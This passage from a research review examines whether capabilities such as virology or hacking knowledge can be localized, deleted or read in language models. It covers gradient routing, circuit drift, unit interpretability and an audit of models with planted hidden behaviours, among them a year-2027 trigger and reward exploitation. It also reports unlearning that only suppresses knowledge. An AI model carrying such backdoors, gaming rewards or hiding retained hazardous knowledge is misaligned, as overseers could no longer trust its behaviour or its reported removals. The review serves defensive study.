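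The two results are compatible. In this experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* scored each edit by how much the model forgot minus the side effects, and did not test whether the forgotten facts could be recovered. An adapter may be good at overriding a fact stored elsewhere, as ROME is. Knowing where a fact is stored seems to matter more when it has to be removed permanently, although the evidence for that is mostly about email addresses.

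When developers don't know in advance where a function is located, searching for it hasn't helped much. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested four localization methods, and none clearly beat edits that ignored location. In one test, deleting the located components lowered accuracy on facts about film directors from 90% to between 66 and 70% before it damaged neighbouring facts. An untargeted method lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but they didn't check its side effects at that level of removal. In another test, the located edits resisted recovery, but so did several edits to random features. Proud and Fram think this is partly because ordinary pretraining scatters related concepts across shared parameters, and they plan to try routing those concepts into removable parameters.

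### Locations that move during finetuning

Even when a function has been located correctly, further training can also make that location out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B and tracked the circuits for particular tasks during training. The 15 datasets covered tasks such as arithmetic, judging the sentiment of film reviews and recalling facts. Each circuit component was a whole weight matrix.

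The researchers measured how much each connection between components affected the output, then added up the sizes of the changes in these effects. If one connection's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the circuit has moved by 0.6. Circuits moved even when the model had answered every example correctly before finetuning. The attention parts of these circuits moved by 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 for tasks the model was initially bad at. MLP parts usually moved less than attention parts. For one set of factual questions, MLP parts moved by 0.41 and attention parts by 1.20.

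Some of this movement may be noise. When Chen and colleagues looked for the same circuit using two different samples of examples, the two rankings of its connections sometimes had a correlation of only about 0.45. They also tested whether a location found before finetuning was useful during it, by letting training change only the located components or the same number of random ones. The table shows the share of questions the model got wrong after unlearning, so higher is better.

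| What the model had to unlearn | All components trained | Random components | Located components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.736 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.955 |

Training fewer components helped, but choosing them by location added almost nothing for the pattern task and two points for biology. The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks to MLP blocks, which carry much of a model's factual knowledge and move less, so an old map of them stays useful for longer. This is mildly encouraging for overseeing hazardous knowledge, but less so for overseeing skills that depend on attention.

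In a further experiment on arithmetic, they finetuned the model once, located the circuit in the finetuned version, and used that location for a second finetuning run from the start. This worked clearly better than using the old location, which suggests that the old location was out of date and not simply wrong. But a developer would have to finetune the model twice.

### Skills spread across many units

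Some functions have no compact location. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to report whether certain bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Each simple skill covered three bits, and each composite skill combined three simple ones. The networks learned two composite skills with no bits in common. The researchers then removed the units that mattered least for one composite skill, stopping while further training could still restore it. Further training could often partly restore the other composite skill too. How entangled the two were depended heavily on the random starting weights.

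Further training with a penalty called group lasso separated them. The penalty is

λ × (sum over units of √(sum of the squares of the unit's weights)).

Suppose a network needs one weight of 3 and one of 4. The penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 if they belong to the same unit and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different units. It therefore favours putting a skill's weights in fewer units and emptying the rest. After training on the wanted skill with this penalty for 10,000 steps, the researchers could remove more units without losing that skill, and could not recover the other skill at any level of pruning.

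The training kept one narrow skill and let everything else decay, but an overseer usually wants to remove one skill and keep everything else.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialize it in Python. Removing random components worked about as well as removing those with the smallest estimated effect on Python, once they had retrained the model. They apparently could not use these estimates to find a compact location for the model's knowledge of Python. They did not test which other skills the pruned models had lost.

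### What an imposed location fixes

Routing during training removes the need to search for where a function is stored, so the failures of causal tracing and similar methods aren't direct evidence against it. Routing also reduces how much a function spreads to other parts of the network, but doesn't eliminate the spread, since GRAM still lets some dual-use text update the shared parameters.

Once the developer stops using routing, a function can move out of its module, because nothing in the loss keeps it there. In the toy model where the answer is a + b, this could happen even if the model learns nothing new in finetuning. Suppose routing has left the general part, a, at 0 and the removable part, b, at 10. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If this lowers b to 9.9, the answer is 0.1 too low, and without a mask, training corrects it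 by raising both parts equally, to 0.05 and 9.95. If this continues, the two parts end up close to 5 each. The answer stays nearly correct throughout, so ordinary tests would show no change, but deleting b would now leave half the answer. Weight decay during a short finetuning run is usually far too weak to move the function this much.

Finetuning that does teach the model about the subject is a more immediate concern. Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of helpful answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues do not know whether these stages would strengthen or erode the separation between GRAM's modules and its core. *LACUNA* doesn't settle the question, because its instruction tuning changed only the last two layers. GRAFT doesn't settle it either, because the modules present during its reinforcement learning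 were new adapters learning a new behaviour rather than pretrained modules that had to keep old knowledge.

A developer would have at least three options. They could train with the virology module on and no masks, but examples about vaccines could then teach virology to the core. They could turn the module off, and the core would learn less virology, but the module would later have to work with a core that had changed without it. Or they could keep routing by label, which requires labels for conversations and for attempts at tasks, where subjects mix more than in scientific papers. To compare the options, researchers could remove the module before and after this training, measure how much virology remains, and put a model pretrained on filtered data through the same stages.

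Localization also carries an opposing risk, since protective behaviour that is concentrated in a few parts may be easier to disable.

### Capabilities that share knowledge

Even if a capability stays where training put it, it can't be separated from another capability that uses the same knowledge. Suppose designing a vaccine and designing a more dangerous pathogen each require 100 pieces of knowledge, 80 of them shared. If the shared 80 are in the core, deleting a pathogen module removes only the other 20, and someone trying to restore the capability has to teach only those 20. If the shared 80 are in the module, deleting it removes all 100, including 80 of the 100 needed to design a vaccine.

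Better routing would let a developer choose between these two outcomes more precisely, but it wouldn't create a third. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate capabilities that overlap substantially. They avoid the choice in their virology module by treating the whole subject as restricted, so vaccine researchers need access to the module too.

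Overlap between tasks may also make a function's location less stable. Chen and colleagues finetuned Mistral-7B on one task while preserving others, and varied the share of components on which the tasks conflicted. As this share rose from 5.9% to 15.6%, the distance that the attention parts of the circuit moved rose from 1.44 to 1.67. The number of other tasks also rose, from two to five, so the overlap may not explain the whole increase.

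Proud and Fram suggest a different way of dividing capabilities, which they have not yet tested. Dangerous projects in biology or computer security require many steps, so disrupting the transitions between steps might do less harm to legitimate work than removing individual facts.

The shared core can also help a model relearn what it lost. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a composite skill covering 16 bits and built from four simple skills. When the training data also included the simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, most of those 27 within about 200 million. Without the simple skills, none of the 40 learned it.

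The researchers call this task fairly contrived, and they taught the simple skills alongside the composite one, not beforehand. But their result suggests how a removed skill could return. A core that contains general biology, chemistry and laboratory methods already has many of the parts of virology, so finetuning may only have to teach the model how to combine them. The same is true of a model trained on filtered data.

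### A module that removes 90% of a skill

On a hypothetical virology test, a full model scores 75% and a model trained without virology scores 25%, so the full model has a 50-point advantage. When the developer deletes the virology module, the full model's score falls to 30%. The deletion removes 45 of the 50 points, or 90% of the measured advantage, but finetuning might still restore much of the skill.

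Suppose the advantage is 50 × k × g points, where k is the share of the knowledge that the model still has and g is how well it can use that knowledge in an answer. Both are 1 in the full model. If the module contained the knowledge, deleting the module might lower k to 0.1 and leave g at 1. If the core contained the knowledge and the module only helped the model use it, deletion might leave k at 1 and lower g to 0.1. The remaining advantage is 5 points in both cases, so the test score can't distinguish them. In the first case, finetuning has to teach the missing 90% of the knowledge. In the second, it only has to restore the model's ability to use knowledge it already has, which might take a few examples.

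The deletion result describes the model before finetuning, which changes its parameters. The result sets a lower limit on what an attacker can get, because the remaining 5 points are available without finetuning, but it sets no upper limit. Finetuning on enough virology text could even raise the score above the original 75%.

The size of the drop also depends on the task. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the full model completes each step 95% of the time. It finishes the project 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If deleting the module lowers the success rate per step to 75%, the model finishes only 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6% of the time. By this measure the deletion has removed 91% of the skill, even though the model still completes three steps out of four. If finetuning then raises the rate per step to 90%, the model finishes 35% of projects, more than half its original rate.

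An overseer therefore needs two recovery curves, one for the model without its module and one for a model that never learned the subject. Each curve shows the score after increasing amounts of finetuning. If the first model regains 40 of its 50 points after a million tokens and the second needs 50 million to gain as much, the deletion left most of the skill easy to recover, despite the 90% drop. If the two curves stay close together, the deletion worked about as well as filtering, but this conclusion holds only up to the largest amount of finetuning tested, which was small in GRAM's case.

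## Whether ordinary networks are readable without special structure

A developer has less reason to train a network to be organized if ordinary networks are already readable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks are mostly readable. Cammarata had helped find some of the best-known examples of tangled units, and he now thinks he misread them.

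### The case that the tangle was a mistake

Those examples came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now says the unit was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. In another example, the network seemed to spread a car feature across a group of dog units and recombine it in later units. Cammarata reexamined this example and found that no later unit reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit that seems to spread out a feature and recombine it.

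Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. He added architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the last layer's units became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smallest networks, units covered broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of units caused them to mix unrelated things, these networks should have had the most mixing, but they did not.

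For language models, the evidence is rougher. Many current models compute a unit's activation by multiplying two numbers, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only 1.7% of units interpretable.

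Better tools, newer models and a generous definition of "one job" each explain some of that change. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts such extensions as part of the unit's main job. He says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing.

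The same news summary paraphrases several sharp replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

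Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible, because someone could correctly label nearly every part of a machine and still be unable to explain how the parts produce a particular result. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question.

### What Goodfire measured

Measurements that Goodfire published in November weaken Potts's objection somewhat. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A description of a unit can therefore leave out its weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret.

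Tigges and colleagues also traced what caused each unit's strong activations and how later components used them. Most units had one role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, including a unit for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. They accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each unit. Using these descriptions, other models could tell with 95% accuracy whether a unit would fire in a passage. Their token-by-token simulations of a unit's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the unit off. The models could also write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

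The 95% figure is the least informative of these for an overseer because it comes from a comparison with random text. The description "chemistry" would be enough to distinguish a passage about nerve agents from most random passages, but it would not help an overseer decide whether the unit responds to nerve agents or to fertilizer.

In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) examined whether the sparsity holds in other models. The reply measured how many units each of 23 open models has to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

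| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their units but a larger number of them. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of units grows 36-fold, so the number needed grows about 20-fold. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, so an overseer would need a way to summarize them even if every description were good.

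The mixture-of-experts design may also make the units look better than they are. Goodfire's test did not alter an expert that is always on, and inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active units, rather than 7.8%, when that expert is included. In two other models, much of the apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model.

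Another gap is the range of text tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on these inputs, and overseers care most about behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

### Using single units for safety work

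In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a member of Anthropic's fellowship program, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the residual stream. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In their samples, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

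Shone and Dunlap then tested the units as safety tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose units using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. This required no extra training or labelled examples. The chosen units generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model by adding units' outgoing weights to its residual stream worked about as well as trained steering methods.

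Shone and Dunlap also ran a blind audit, whose numbers appear in the Ifeng (凤凰网) news article *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The auditor, an AI model called Claude Opus 5.5, examined 68 finetuned models. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as a planted false belief or a habit of exploiting rewards, and ten did not. Claude audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

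| Auditor's tools | Hidden behaviour correctly identified |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main direction of change from finetuning | 61% |
| Both, plus readings from individual units | 75% |

One model brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with unit readings identified it all three times.

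The units themselves account for the rise from 61 to 75%, since the second auditor could already look inside the model. The method also compares each unit with the same unit before finetuning. A developer usually has that earlier version of the model, but the comparison doesn't help with behaviour the model learned in pretraining.

These results weaken the case for using a spatial layout to make networks easier to read. The main expected benefit was that an overseer who found one relevant unit would find the others next to it. If every unit has a usable description, the overseer can search the descriptions instead, wherever the units are. This applies most directly to TopoLoss, because in language models it arranges the same hidden units that Goodfire and Shone and Dunlap read.

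### Readable knowledge that is hard to remove

Being able to follow how a network recalls a fact doesn't make the fact easy to remove. Shone and Dunlap found that the units involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts, so a person can follow the recall. But for 15 of 18 facts, they had to switch off between 44 and 273 units before the model got the fact wrong, according to 凤凰网. When they switched off the units for the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer.

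Some rough arithmetic shows how this would scale. The models had about 460,000 hidden units each. Suppose a dangerous subject consists of 1,000 facts, and each fact uses a random 100 units. Deleting all of them would remove

1 − (1 − 100 / 460,000)^1,000 ≈ 20%

of the model's hidden units. Real facts about one subject share units, so the true number would be lower. But harmless facts share units with them too. The unit that helps the model name a password cracker also helps it name an evangelist, and knowing exactly what that unit does is no help in deleting one without damaging the other.

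Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that had gone through unlearning to remove knowledge useful for hacking. The usual test is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, on which some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

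凤凰网 describes two ways the methods hid the knowledge. Some methods trained the model so that text about cybersecurity disrupted its calculations. Others let the answer form in the middle layers but suppressed it just before the output by amplifying units that are active on all text. These units became 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with one method. In a few of the models, resetting a few dozen units to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. With two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

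The nine other models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form this test doesn't detect. Finetuning them would help show which. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used finetuning to test earlier unlearning methods. They retrained models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, and accuracy on other deleted facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set returned to 88% of its original level.

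To read a function in a network, a developer needs the units that carry it to have understandable roles. Removing the function requires those units to do little else, and no other units to carry it. Ordinary networks seem to meet the first condition fairly well and the second much less well. Gradient routing aims for the second and doesn't need the first, so a developer could delete a virology module without understanding any of its units, as long as the module contains all the model's virology knowledge and little else. The fact that ordinary networks have legible units is therefore a weak argument against routing, although such units could help a developer check what a module has learned.

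### A fair comparison with an ordinary model

Arguing about whether a network is "clean" or "organized" doesn't establish which network is safer to deploy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, proposed judging interpretability work by what it achieves. The team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. It also advises starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

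Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. One reason, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports this standard, warns that the more researchers optimize a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it stands for. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before those theories existed. That is a reasonable defence of basic research into how networks organize themselves, but a poor reason to deploy a less capable model today.

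Applied to organized networks, the standard calls for a comparison that holds three things constant: the task, the budget and the overseer.

The budget has to include the cost of organizing the model. Suppose an organized model costs $100 million to train and has a compute ratio of 0.95 on general text, so an ordinary model could match its capability for about $95 million. The ordinary model's overseer should then have the other $5 million to spend on labels, probes and audits. If training the organized model required labelled data, as gradient routing does, the ordinary model's overseer should have the same labels for training a classifier. The organized model's overseer should also be able to use every ordinary tool, because the question is what the organization adds to them.

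Those tools are strong. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the model's last layer did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. The researchers had not tested either method against attackers who knew about it, so the comparison should include that test too. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking while a model is working.

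*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents given these descriptions did better than the baselines at open-ended investigation of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

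The right opponent and measurement depend on the task.

| Task | Organized model | Ordinary model | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Activity in a patch or module | Probe trained with the same labels | Misses on new kinds of attack, at the same rate of false alarms |
| Finding hidden behaviours | Map or modules, plus ordinary tools | Unit descriptions and natural language autoencoders | Share of planted behaviours found in the same time |
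| Changing one behaviour | Edit to a patch or module | Steering with chosen units | Side effects, for the same change in the behaviour |
| Removing a capability | Deletion of a module | Training on filtered data | Performance after increasing amounts of finetuning |

Roland and colleagues' tests of GRAM come close to what the last row describes, since they compared it with filtering and then tried to recover the knowledge. Research on spatial layouts has no equivalent test. The patching experiment on topographic vision transformers, for instance, compared against randomly chosen units, and no competent overseer would choose units at random.

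Shone and Dunlap's audit would be a good template for the second row. Researchers could plant the same 58 behaviours in an organized model and an ordinary one of equal ability, then give the same auditor the same number of steps on each. A separate team should choose the behaviours, so that the designers of the layout can't tune it to the test. Researchers should introduce some of the behaviours during pretraining, which leaves the auditor no earlier version of the model for comparison.
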